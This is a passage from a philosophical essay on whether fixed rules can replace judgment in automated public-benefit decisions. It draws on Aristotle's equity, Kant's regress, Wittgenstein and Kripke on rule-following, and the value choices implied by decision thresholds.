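Someone who defends fixed rules because they want fewer errors, equal treatment or predictable decisions only needs to remove judgment from how the rules are applied. Removing judgment altogether would undermine their case, because the claim that 50 errors are better than 86 depends on somebody's judgment about which decisions were wrong.

Even a government run entirely by software might still involve judgment. The philosopher Zsolt Kapelner considers such a government in *Artificial Intelligence*, a journal issue edited by Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky (2019). He answers the objection that humans would have to supply the system's values by pointing out that human rulers also get their values from parents and teachers, and can still make their own decisions. But the algorithms he imagines would settle questions of value by emulating human deliberation,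 so they would take over judgment from people. Kapelner rejects the arrangement because he thinks it would restrict people's freedom too much.

Anyone defending fixed rules also needs people to keep exercising judgment after the system starts running. A rule that errs in 50 cases this year may err in 200 after employers change how they pay their staff. If no official looks at individual cases, the agency will have to learn about the extra errors from audits, complaints or the courts.

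## Equity and practical wisdom: the argument that general rules need correction

Schauer would leave some of a rule's mistakes uncorrected, because officials who try to correct them may do more harm than good. Aristotle also thought that even a well-made law will give the wrong answer in some cases, but he concluded that someone should correct it in those cases. He called this correction *epieikeia*, or equity, and regarded it as a kind of justice.

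### Aristotle's argument

The argument comes from *Book 5* of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and runs roughly as follows:

1. Every law is general, so it covers a whole class of cases.
2. On some matters, no general statement is correct in every case.
3. Where lawmakers need a general law on such a matter, they adopt what is right for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong.
4. The fault lies in the nature of practical affairs, and not in the law or the lawmaker.
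5. So when a case arises that the law gets wrong because of its generality, it is right to correct the omission, by deciding as the lawmaker would have done if she had been present and had known the facts.

This also solves a puzzle Aristotle begins with. People praise both equity and justice, but if equity departs from what is just, it is hard to see how both can be good. He answers that equity departs only from legal justice, and that it is better than the law's mistake but not better than justice itself.

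The argument depends mostly on Aristotle's claim that no general statement can be correct for some matters. This is stronger than saying that lawmakers cannot foresee everything, a problem a drafter might eventually solve by adding exceptions. Aristotle thinks that where the thing to be measured is indefinite, the standard must be indefinite too. He compares equity to the lead strip that builders on Lesbos used as a rule, which bent to the shape of each stone. A decision about a single case should fit its facts in the same way. The strip is still a measure, though, and an official who decides as she pleases is not practicing equity, just as a mason who bends the strip to suit himself learns nothing about the stone.

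Asking what the lawmaker would have said gives the official a standard to follow, but it helps less when the lawmaker wanted no exceptions. A legislature asked about one of Schauer's capable fifteen-year-olds might still refuse to let him drive, because it doesn't trust police officers to assess maturity at the roadside. Equity would then require the official to enforce the rule. Aristotle and Schauer therefore disagree less than they first appear to, and much of their disagreement is about how often a sensible lawmaker would have wanted the exception.

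### The late wages again

Whoever wrote the invented agency's rule for recovering the 400 presumably assumed that the money a claimant receives in a month is about what they earned in it. That is true of most people in most months, but not of the claimant whose employer paid three months' wages in March. If the rule was meant to support people who earn less than 1,000 a month, its author would have counted the wages as 600 for each month, and an officer applying equity would waive the debt.

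A claimant who earns 1,010 every month has a different complaint. She may think the limit is too low or the loss of the whole 400 too harsh, but the rule is working as its author intended, so equity in Aristotle's sense does not help her. She needs a change in the law.

Danielle Johnson's case fits the argument well, because nobody seems to have raised the problem of shifting paydays while the benefit was being designed. But the problem affected so many people in the same way that the government could amend the regulations instead of deciding each case separately. Aristotle's argument implies that an amended rule will have exceptions of its own. Suppose the invented agency decides to count wages in the month when the claimant did the work. That fixes the problem of late wages, but a claimant who earns 1,100 in January from an employer who goes bankrupt without paying her must return her January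 benefit, even though she received no wages.

If Aristotle is right, a system that relies on general rules alone will treat some people wrongly, and someone ought to correct those mistakes. This is a reason not to remove judgment from the application of rules unless someone can review the decisions later. It does not show that a government cannot run such a system, or that correcting its mistakes will always be worthwhile.

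### When the letter should give way

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas developed the idea in his *Summa Theologiae*. In the article *Whether he who is under a law may act beside the letter*, he imagines a besieged city with a law that the gates must stay shut. If the enemy is chasing some of the city's defenders towards the walls, keeping the gates shut would defeat the purpose of the law, so the people inside should open them. *Question 120 Epieikeia*, from a later part of the work, gives the example of the law that people must return what others leave with them for safekeeping. Following that law would be bad when a madman demands his sword back in a rage.

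Aquinas argues that every law will fail somewhere because human acts can vary in infinitely many ways. Infinite variety isn't quite enough by itself, since a child can learn a rule that identifies all of the infinitely many even numbers. The variations must also matter ethically in ways that no finite list of features captures. Aquinas adds that even a lawmaker who could foresee every case shouldn't list them all, because the law would become confusing. Software weakens this second argument a little, since a program can easily work through a thousand exceptions, although claimants would still have to understand them.

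Aquinas is stricter about who may depart from the letter of the law than his examples suggest. People may act on their own if the danger is too sudden to allow them to ask. Otherwise only those in authority may make an exception, and anyone in doubt should follow the letter or consult them. A benefit agency could do something similar by having its software pause any recovery that looks unusual and pass it to an officer with the power to waive it. This only partly answers Schauer's worry about overconfident officials, because Aquinas relies on the harm being evident, and Schauer's police officer was convinced that her suspect was dangerous.

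### Recognizing an exception

Someone has to notice that a case is exceptional before anyone can correct the rule. Aristotle describes the ability to notice this in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says that practical wisdom deals with particulars as well as general truths. A person who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, is less useful to a patient than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Similarly, an officer may accept that a payroll fault is a reason not to recover money, but she also has to recognize one when she comes across it.

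Aristotle likens this recognition to seeing that a figure is a triangle. It takes experience, which is why he thinks young people can excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom. It also takes good character. A clever person can find the means to any goal, good or bad, but a practically wise person must aim at the right one, and wickedness distorts people's view of what that is.

But some mistakes in the late-wages case come from missing information rather than a lack of wisdom. An income record of 0, 0 and 1,800 could belong to a worker whose payroll failed or to a seasonal worker who earned everything in March. Even the wisest officer could not tell which from those three numbers and would have to ask for the payslips. A program that collected the same payslips and had a rule for reading them would avoid this error.

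### Whether anyone could write ethics down

Laws have to be short enough to publish and follow. Philosophers have also asked whether any finite set of rules, however long, could fully capture correct ethical judgment. John McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that none could.

McDowell starts from the example of a kind person, who is reliably sensitive to what situations require. She must be able to tell when the important fact is that somebody else has a right to something, and not simply spare people's feelings. Kindness therefore involves fairness, and by the same reasoning every virtue involves the others. McDowell finds it implausible that anyone could write down what this person knows as a general principle and deduce each of her judgments from it and the facts of the case. However carefully people drew up a code of their own moral views, cases would turn up in which applying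 it mechanically struck them as wrong, and not necessarily because they had changed their minds.

Many readers will recognize the experience of finding a case that a moral code gets wrong, but it doesn't prove that ethics can't be codified. A skeptic can say that each such case only shows that the code was unfinished. McDowell replies that the belief in an underlying code is a prejudice about what rationality involves, and he uses Wittgenstein's work on following rules to argue against it. His conclusion also depends on a demanding idea of virtue, in which real kindness never leads anyone to act wrongly. Rules for kindness would be easier to write if kindness meant only regard for other people's feelings, but something else would have to determine when those feelings should give way.

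Jonathan Dancy holds a more radical view, moral particularism. A Harvard seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), gives its original formulation as the view that there are no "substantial, finite, exceptionless moral principles". Dancy supports it mainly by arguing that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and not in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I learn that you stole it from a library. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that exceptions can have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that Aristotle might reasonably count as the "forefather" of the view. He would be a moderate particularist, since he describes equity as correcting general laws that he thinks lawmakers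 were right to pass.

One argument against particularism is that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so a full enough description of a situation, together with the right verdict on it, would be a principle with no exceptions. But such a principle might be endlessly long, or so specific that it never applied twice, and Dancy denies only that there are exceptionless principles that are both finite and substantial.

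Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that fair acts must share a pattern that one could, in principle, describe without moral words. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts fair or unfair and then applies the words to new acts, mostly as other people do. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think this would be impossible without such a pattern. A particularist can answer that people also learn to recognize faces without being able to state a rule for doing it. That seems right, but a particularist who says this concedes that people can learn a great deal from examples, which becomes important when the learner is a machine.

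Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles in *Principled Ethics* (2006), deny that Dancy's point about reasons supports particularism, because a principle can contain its own conditions. "Pleasure counts in favor of an action unless the pleasure is sadistic" is general, but it lets pleasure count in some cases and not in others. They see a full set of principles as a goal that people have not yet reached.

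A benefit agency needs a good account of when to recover a debt, not a code for the whole of ethics, so it can leave much of this dispute open. It may be able to compile a fairly complete list of payroll problems even if particularism is true.

### Practical wisdom in a machine

If ethics can't be written down as rules, it may seem that no machine can exercise ethical judgment. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2015, and added that even a machine that made the right choice wouldn't make it for the right reasons.

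Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, make a similar argument based on Aristotle. They grant, for the sake of argument, that developers could train a system on many praiseworthy decisions until it had the morals of a nice teenager, who means well and does the right thing in ordinary situations. An adult with practical wisdom also knows when to break a rule and what to do instead. Suppose you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then get the chance to travel to a concert by a band you have always wanted to see. The teenager would insist that you keep your promise, but some adults would forgive you for going.

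The same difficulty arises where more is at stake. Hospitals must sometimes put respect for the individual patient first, and sometimes fairness to everyone who needs treatment. Groff and Symons doubt that training could teach a machine which to put first in a given case. Further examples might show it how to rank the two principles, but that ranking could conflict with something else. They think the only rule that would always work is to do what the practically wise person would do, and nobody can program that.

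One reply is that a learned model doesn't need an explicit code. The developers of a language model don't write a principle for each kind of case. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit their examples and feedback. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that fair acts share a pattern, this method has some chance of finding it. A particularist who compares moral judgment to trained perception also has no obvious reason to deny that a machine could acquire such judgment through training.

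A trained model is a program and in that sense runs on rules, but they are rules of arithmetic. To exclude it, Groff and Symons would have to show that no computation could arrive at wise decisions, which is a much stronger claim than that no list of ethical principles could. They come close to making this stronger claim true by definition, as Startari did with his thesis, because they describe practical wisdom as a power that nobody can turn into a program. Their evidence about actual systems comes from chatbots of around 2022 and is weak evidence about later ones. They also accept that a follower of Kant or a utilitarian could reject their conclusion.

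The reply shows only that uncodifiability does not rule out machine judgment, and it applies only to systems that learn from examples. Aristotle's argument still applies in full to a program that compares a month's income with 1,000.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects to moral machines on grounds that don't depend on whether ethics can be codified. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma and has organs that could save three other people. Adam installs an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, unlike using an app to calculate mortgage payments, because an ethical dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. Adam also remains responsible for whatever happens to his father. The argument is persuasive for Adam's choice, but less so for a benefit office's decisions.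 A claimant's debt shouldn't depend on which officer opens the file, so any competent officer should be able to make the decision in another's place.

### The right ruling without a reason

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues against AI judges, even perfectly accurate ones. He imagines a "syntax monster" that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only statistical patterns in other texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain characters tend to appear after certain others. That explains the ruling without giving any justification for it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could laugh and walk away. Any AI that works from correlations would have the same defect, however good its predictions.

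Volokh's expert panel would be satisfied if the machine's written opinion was persuasive. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that reasons given after a decision were not its basis. He thinks the basis matters because many legal cases have no right outcome in advance. In his view, an outcome becomes right partly because people can defend the process that produced it, and he finds a process based on reasons easier to defend than one based on correlations.

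Ebrahimi Afrouzi stresses that his standard is very low. A human judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, because "there is a rule that says so" is at least the right kind of answer, even when the rule is pointless or corrupt. A clerk who recovered the late wages without a moment's thought would therefore meet it too, but a model would not, even if it predicted exactly the waiver a wise officer would have granted. So this is not an argument for equity. He also extends his objection to payment orders that judges copy from software, which is hard to reconcile with his concession if the software applies a stated rule.

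Juries are a problem for Ebrahimi Afrouzi because they give no reasons for their verdicts. He calls this objection powerful but only sketches some replies, such as that juries settle questions of fact. A deeper problem is that human judgment also depends on physical processes in the brain that justify nothing. He replies that people reason consciously, at a level that no account of neurons can replace, while a model's statistics are the highest level at which one can describe what it does. He gives little argument for this claim about models, and someone who thinks that a model might respond to reasons by means of its statistics would reject it.

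### Keeping people in practice

Aristotle thought that people acquire practical wisdom through experience, so handing decisions to machines might weaken it even if the machines are accurate and unbiased. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman have made this argument about hiring, lending and the allocation of resources. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) reconstructs their reasoning from the premise that exercising reason well is the distinctive function of human beings and part of flourishing. People who stop making everyday judgments therefore lose some of their ability to judge, and with it part of what makes a human life go well.

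Yang, writing in an undergraduate philosophy journal, replies that the loss will be limited because machines cannot bear responsibility. Even a very sophisticated machine would lack the emotions through which people recognize what matters morally, such as shame or pain at another's suffering. Yang concludes that people will have to stay involved, and may even improve their judgment by working with machines. But people can be responsible for a decision without thinking about it. The officials who "rubber stamp" automated decisions are nominally responsible for them, and so were the staff who never averaged a carer's earnings. Neither side offers measurements of whether people's judgment declines.

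Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, consider, mostly through military examples, how people should use systems whose workings they cannot inspect. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing, which might make a human hesitate to shoot. Wood and Rebera hold that no one can codify this sensitivity, partly because engineers would probably have built it into the machines if they could. But the fact that engineers have not done so is weak evidence that they cannot, especially for systems that learn from examples.

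Wood and Rebera's more original suggestion is that judgment is a limited resource, which tiredness and overload deplete. They think a commander should avoid opaque systems by default, but should consider using one if handling everything herself would leave her unable to judge well when it matters, and if simpler systems and other people cannot take on enough of the work. She also has to know her own limits, and they doubt she could find these by following a general rule.

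A benefit officer with hundreds of files a day is in a similar position. If software handled the plain cases, she would have time to find out why a claimant's wages all arrived in March, but someone would still have to decide which cases were plain. Wood and Rebera also note that veterans use up less judgment than novices because experience has trained their intuitions. New officers may get much of that experience from routine files.

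## The regress argument: why applying a rule takes more than rules

Aristotle's equity corrects rules that give the wrong answer in an unusual case. Immanuel Kant pointed out that even a faultless rule settles nothing until someone decides that a particular case falls under it. He argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that further rules can never fully take over this task. He called the ability to do it judgment, and defined it as "the capacity to subsume under rules" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*). To subsume a case under a rule is to recognize that the rule covers it.

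### Kant's regress

The argument has four steps:

1. A rule is general, so using it means deciding whether the case at hand falls under it.
2. Someone might offer a further rule for making that decision.
3. The further rule is general too, so using it calls for another decision of the same kind.
4. This is true of every rule anyone adds, so at some point a person must apply a rule without a rule for applying it.

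Kant concluded that judgment is a talent, which people can practice but cannot learn from instructions. A doctor, judge or politician may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them. Some lack the talent, so they understand a rule in general but can't tell whether a case falls under it. Others have had too little practice. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgment, but he warned that they seldom fit a rule exactly and that people who rely on them may come to use rules as formulas without understanding them as principles. According to Dunn (2020), in *What is orientation in judgment?*, Kant had noted before the *Critique* that there can be no rules for applying rules.

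The late wages illustrate the regress. The invented agency's claimant received three months' wages in March, and the agency must decide whether the whole 1,800 is income "in" March. It could add a rule that income belongs to the month in which the claimant receives it. That would settle her case, but someone now has to decide when a person receives money. Her employer might send a payment on the last evening of February, and her bank might credit it on 1 March. So the agency adds that claimants receive money when it reaches their account, but another claimant's wages go into her mother's account because she has no account of her own. A rule about accounts that claimants "control" might cover her, but an officer would have to decide what counts as control.

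Each new rule resolves a real question, and the agency may never need more than five. Kant's argument implies only that when the officer stops consulting rules and enters a figure, she applies the last rule without another rule for how to apply it. This is usually so easy that she doesn't notice. The argument doesn't imply that the list of rules must go on forever, or that most cases are hard.

Kant made an exception for mathematics, which he thought could specify in advance the cases its concepts apply to. Comparing 1,800 with the limit of 1,000 is mathematics, but treating a late payment as 1,800 of March income is not. If McDowell is wrong and someone could write a complete code of ethics, Kant's argument would apply to that too. A person using the code would still have to recognize that a particular remark was the kind of cruelty it forbade.

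### Wittgenstein's pupil

In *The Regress Argument in Kant, Wittgenstein, and the Pittsburgh “Pragmatists”*, Margolis argues that Kant could dismiss the regress only because of his wider theory of what the mind contributes to experience before any observation. Margolis thinks Ludwig Wittgenstein instead dismantled the problem, and he objects to treating the two as sharing a solution. Kant asks how a person recognizes that a case falls under a rule, while Wittgenstein asks what makes any response to a rule the correct one.

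In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who trains a pupil to write number series in response to orders such as "+2", and tests him on numbers up to 1,000. When the pupil continues past 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. He behaves as if the order meant adding 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000 and 6 up to 3,000. Repeating the old examples won't help, because they all fit that rule too. The teacher could explain that she wanted him to write every second number, but they would then disagree about what follows from that sentence.

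Wittgenstein thinks people can follow a rule without interpreting it. If they always needed an interpretation to get from a rule to an action, "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any action fits the rule on some interpretation. Any action would also conflict with the rule on some other interpretation, so there would be no difference between following it and breaking it. Wittgenstein thinks this paradox rests on a misunderstanding, because an interpretation only replaces one statement of the rule with another. Someone who runs out of justifications for how they follow a rule is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." People go by a signpost, for example, because they have learned to react to it in a certain way and because there is a custom of using signposts.

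Wittgenstein's answer gives defenders of judgment less support than they might expect, because he thinks following a rule requires training and a shared practice but not deliberation at every step. "I obey the rule blindly," he writes. An officer who enters March wages under March, as her colleagues do, is following a rule in his sense even if she doesn't deliberate.

### Kripke's skeptic and the machine

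In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a skeptical argument, which he presented as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out his example. You have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

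x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your past answers fit both functions, and if you meant quus, the correct answer is 5. The skeptic accepts that your memory and arithmetic are sound, but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the candidates Kripke rejects, including your tendency to answer with the sum, an image in your mind, and the idea that you work like an adding machine. Kripke finds it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything, so he proposes that other people can properly say you mean plus if your answers agree with theirs often enough. Philosophers still dispute both the argument and this solution.

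Wittgenstein thought a machine's parts seem to fix every answer in advance because people treat the machine as if it were a drawing of a machine, forgetting that real parts can bend, break or melt. That impression may make a machine look like a better candidate than a person for applying rules without judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* draws the same distinction for computers, since a physical machine can overheat in a way an abstract one can't.

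Kripke developed this point in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs from a transcript. The lecture criticized functionalism, one version of which compares the mind to software running on the brain, but much of it applies to any physical computer. A machine produces finitely many answers before it breaks down for good. If those answers fit multiplication, they also fit "nultiplication", a function that matches multiplication until the numbers become unimaginably large and then gives zero. We can't settle which function the machine computes by saying that it would have multiplied those numbers too if nothing had gone wrong. Something has gone wrong only if the machine has departed from what it was supposed to do, and that is the point in dispute. A machine malfunctions only relative to a program. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*,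 observes that even a machine with a stuck gear could be working perfectly relative to an eccentric program.

The invented agency could face this problem in practice. Suppose its software stores only the last six digits of a monthly income. A claimant who receives 1,000,500 in one month appears in the records with 500, so the agency lets her keep her benefit. The software has failed if it was meant to recover the payment whenever income exceeds 1,000, but it has worked correctly if it was meant to do so whenever the last six digits exceed 1,000. Every earlier decision fits both rules, because no previous claimant had received a million in a month.

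Several readers of Feser's blog replied that an engineer could inspect the machine and work out what it will do with inputs it has never received. That is often true, and an engineer who examined the agency's software would find the six-digit limit. But she would still need to know what the software is supposed to do. One reader added that a circuit doesn't even determine what its voltages stand for. For example, a circuit's output might be high when at least one of its two inputs is high, and only then. This circuit computes "or" if high voltage means 1, but "and" if high voltage means 0, because its output is then 1 only when both inputs are.

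For a manufactured computer, we can usually find out which rule it is meant to follow. Burgess notes that people overlook Kripke's problem because someone designed computers to carry out particular procedures. The agency can ask the people who commissioned its software which rule they wanted, but that answer comes from people and their documents, not from the machine.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, rejects Kripke's argument, maintaining that a small, natural addition to the standard account of computation lets us say, without circularity, which function a physical system computes. If he is right, there may be a fact about which function the agency's software computes. Someone would still have to compare that function with the one the benefit rule requires.

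### Execution without interpretation

The best objection to using the regress argument against automation is that computers don't interpret their instructions. The regress threatens someone who consults a rule and wonders how to apply it, and a processor does neither. When the benefit program reaches the comparison with 1,000, its circuits settle into one state or another, and the next step follows. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) makes this case with Wittgenstein's own distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with it, which does not. The paper concludes that a computer does not literally follow rules, and it describes running a program as a "purely causal, mechanical procedure".

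The same paper quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that people can understand a computer as executing a program only if they treat its processor as responding to meaningful instructions. The paper argues in response that such descriptions are irrelevant to how the computer functions. Both claims can be true, because people may need these descriptions to understand the computer even if it runs without them.

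The objection is right about execution. Physical causes end the regress, so Kant's argument doesn't show that a program needs judgment to get from its inputs to its outputs, and it gives no reason to doubt Startari's claim that a formal system can run without judgment. But Wittgenstein also distinguished the causes of an action from its justification. The causes explain why the program recovered 400 from the claimant in March. They don't settle whether it applied the benefit rule to her correctly, which depends on what its inputs stand for, whether the program matches the rule people intended, and what counts as a malfunction.

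The program compares whatever numbers it receives. If the March field contains 1,800, someone has decided that a late payment belongs there, or has set up a payroll feed that puts it there. The same goes for a bonus, or for money that a claimant's sister sends to repay a loan. The agency could write another program to classify payments, but that program would also need inputs, and someone would have to decide what those stood for. A designer can make these decisions once for a million claimants.

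In *Computational Intention*, Turner gives a logical definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The definition only describes a relationship between numbers until somebody gives it authority over a program. It then becomes a specification, and the program can be right or wrong against it. A benefit regulation works similarly. If a programmer writes "1,000 or more" where the regulation has "exceeds 1,000", the software will run normally and recover money from a claimant who earned exactly 1,000. This is an error because people treat the regulation as the authority and the code as the thing to correct. They also have to agree on what the regulation means, and programmers can read the same law differently.

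Deciding what counts as a malfunction depends on the same authority. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) say that an artifact dysfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and they argue that whether software can malfunction as other artifacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which it is analyzed. On the High Court's reading of the universal credit regulation, the calculator was getting Danielle Johnson's awards wrong, but on the Court of Appeal's reading the same calculator was working them out as the regulation required, and the fault lay in the regulation.

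Jeff Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, asks which of a computer's users gets to stipulate what it computes, and leaves the question open. For a system that administers a public benefit, the candidates might include the minister, the software supplier, the officials and the courts, who may disagree.

Testing the software before launch helps, but it can miss errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), which uses addition to evaluate AI models, argues that other people hold a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct her, whereas a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments about fixed cases. A set of test claims that the agency wrote before launch would also be fixed, and would have missed the six-digit error unless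 someone had thought to include a very large income. Complaints and appeals can supply the continuing correction that such tests lack.

### Interpretive or ethical

Kant's argument concerns judgment in general. A doctor uses judgment to decide whether a rash is measles, but that isn't a decision about what anyone ought to do. So the argument alone isn't enough to show that a benefit system needs ethical judgment.

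Many of the agency's decisions resemble the botanist's. An officer who works out whether a smudged figure on a payslip is a 3 or an 8 is interpreting evidence, even though a family's income may depend on the result. The late wages are different because "income in March" can reasonably mean money the claimant received in March or money she earned in March. If the officer chooses between these readings by asking whether a claimant should bear the cost of an employer's mistake, the officer is making an ethical judgment. A rule that waives debts in cases of "undue hardship" requires such a judgment more directly, because the officer must evaluate the hardship to tell whether the rule applies.

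An official might choose a reading without making an ethical judgment, even when the choice affects how much money a person has to live on. For example, she might choose the date of receipt only because payroll records already contain it. A critic could fairly say that she ought to have made an ethical judgment, but that wouldn't show that she did.

A skeptic can therefore accept the whole regress argument and still hold that a system contains no ethical judgment, as long as he admits that its makers and users used the kind of judgment a botanist uses.

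## Value choices that designers make before the system runs

Some of the choices made in designing a benefit system are hard to describe as classification, though its makers might claim that classifying is all they did. If a program flags people for suspected fraud, its designers must decide how strong the evidence has to be, and a sensible answer depends on how bad it is to accuse an innocent person. Several writers therefore think that taking judgment out of individual decisions only moves it to an earlier stage.

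### The "law of conservation of judgment"

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, the legal scholars Coan and Surden (2025) ask whether language models could give judges objective answers to constitutional questions. They conclude that no model can, and propose a "law of conservation of judgment", which holds that when people remove judgment from one part of the process, it "inevitably pops up somewhere else". In a shorter version, *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), they explain that a judge who delegates a case to a model still has to choose the model, frame the question and decide what instructions to give it.

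Coan and Surden call the analogy with physics "rough and suggestive rather than precise", partly because nobody can readily measure judgment. Without a unit of judgment, nobody can say whether the total stays the same, as energy does, when an afternoon of a designer's work replaces the decisions of a thousand officers. The analogy then supports only the weaker claim that the same questions come up again somewhere else. Their subject, constitutional law, is also unusually contentious, though they accept that some disputes have clear answers and that an algorithm might resolve these quickly.

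They illustrated the law with a small simulation on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two models from 2023 and 2024 that developers have long since replaced. Each model had to write opinions as a US Supreme Court justice on two questions from recent cases. One was whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus is viable are unconstitutional. The other was whether to overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions. Coan and Surden put both questions in four ways:

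- without naming a method of interpretation;
- with an instruction to follow the liberal approach of Justices Brennan and Marshall;
- with a brief instruction to be an originalist, who reads the Constitution as the public would have understood it when it was adopted;
- with a longer account of originalism, on which the original meaning is often unclear and judges may fill the gaps with precedent and moral reasoning.

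The two models gave the same eight answers, but the answers depended on the prompt. When the prompt specified no interpretive method or the liberal one, both models followed the precedents of the time and upheld abortion rights and race-conscious admissions. With a brief instruction to apply originalism, they rejected both. With a longer account of originalism, they upheld the abortion right again. (On admissions, the article's table shows both models still overruling *Grutter*, but according to its text they followed precedent.) Coan and Surden then supplied standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could produce, and both models reversed every answer.

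Coan and Surden say this was not a robust experiment. It does show that a user's wording could determine the outcome with those models, but it doesn't show that the user had weighed anything. A judge might, for example, type "originalist" because it was the first word that came to mind.

Sometimes a model's training determines a choice that the user left open. The Third Amendment restricts the quartering of soldiers in private houses. Coan and Surden asked GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus whether it would stop a state governor from moving into one. GPT-4o's answer was no, because a governor isn't a soldier. Claude 3 Opus's answer was yes, with the explanation that the amendment covers any agent of the government. The question didn't specify whether to read "soldier" literally, and the models' training led to different readings.

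### What a threshold implies

The choices are easier to examine in a program that acts on a prediction. Suppose the invented benefit agency buys a model that estimates the probability p that a claimant is hiding income. Let c_FP be the cost of a false accusation (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of missing a real case (a false negative). If the agency accuses the claimant, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP, because she is innocent with probability 1 − p. If it leaves her alone, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Accusing her is the less costly option when

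p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

A designer who sets the threshold at 0.5 therefore treats a false accusation and a missed case as equally bad. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed case, since 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and a threshold of 0.1 implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false accusation.

Suppose an agency estimates that each of 1,000 claimants has a 0.7 probability of being guilty. With a threshold of 0.5, the agency accuses all of them, including about 300 who are innocent. With a threshold of 0.9, it accuses none and misses about 700 guilty ones. More data might improve the estimates, but it can't show how many missed cases are as bad as one false accusation.

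The formula works only if the probabilities are right. If the model is overconfident, and only half of the people it scores at 0.9 are hiding income, the agency will accuse far more innocent people than it meant to. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes this point about cost-based thresholds in general.

Some designers state how they weigh one kind of error against another. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system that helps decide whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual sequence or route it outside that sequence. In the main results, wrongly moving a kidney out of sequence counts as half as serious as wrongly keeping it in, so the system keeps a kidney in sequence when the estimated probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds. The paper also tests six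 other ratios, so readers who disagree with this weighting can see what difference it makes.

When nobody states the weights, a reader can work them out by applying the formula in reverse. According to Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, an American guideline recommends considering preventive drugs for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. Under the simple formula, that threshold implies that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 59 times worse than treating one who won't, though the doctors who wrote the guideline may never have thought of that number.

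Using one threshold for everybody also depends on values. A family with savings can wait out a mistaken fraud investigation more easily than a family without, so the formula would give them different thresholds. Dominitz and Manski compared policies by their maximum regret, which is the furthest a policy could fall short of the best decisions in any situation the planner considers possible. In one simulated setting, where the stakes differed widely among four groups, accurate predictions with the best single threshold had a maximum regret of 0.28. The figure was 0.20 for deciding without any data and zero for accurate predictions with a suitable threshold for each group. An agency that still prefers a single threshold because it values equal treatment for its own sake, as Scalia did, is making a value judgment.

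### Rudner's argument

The formula is a precise version of an argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner gave in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely proves one, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If he is right, value judgments enter scientific reasoning itself as well as the choice of what to study.

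Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide what to do. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem arises. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that assigning a probability is not accepting anything. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

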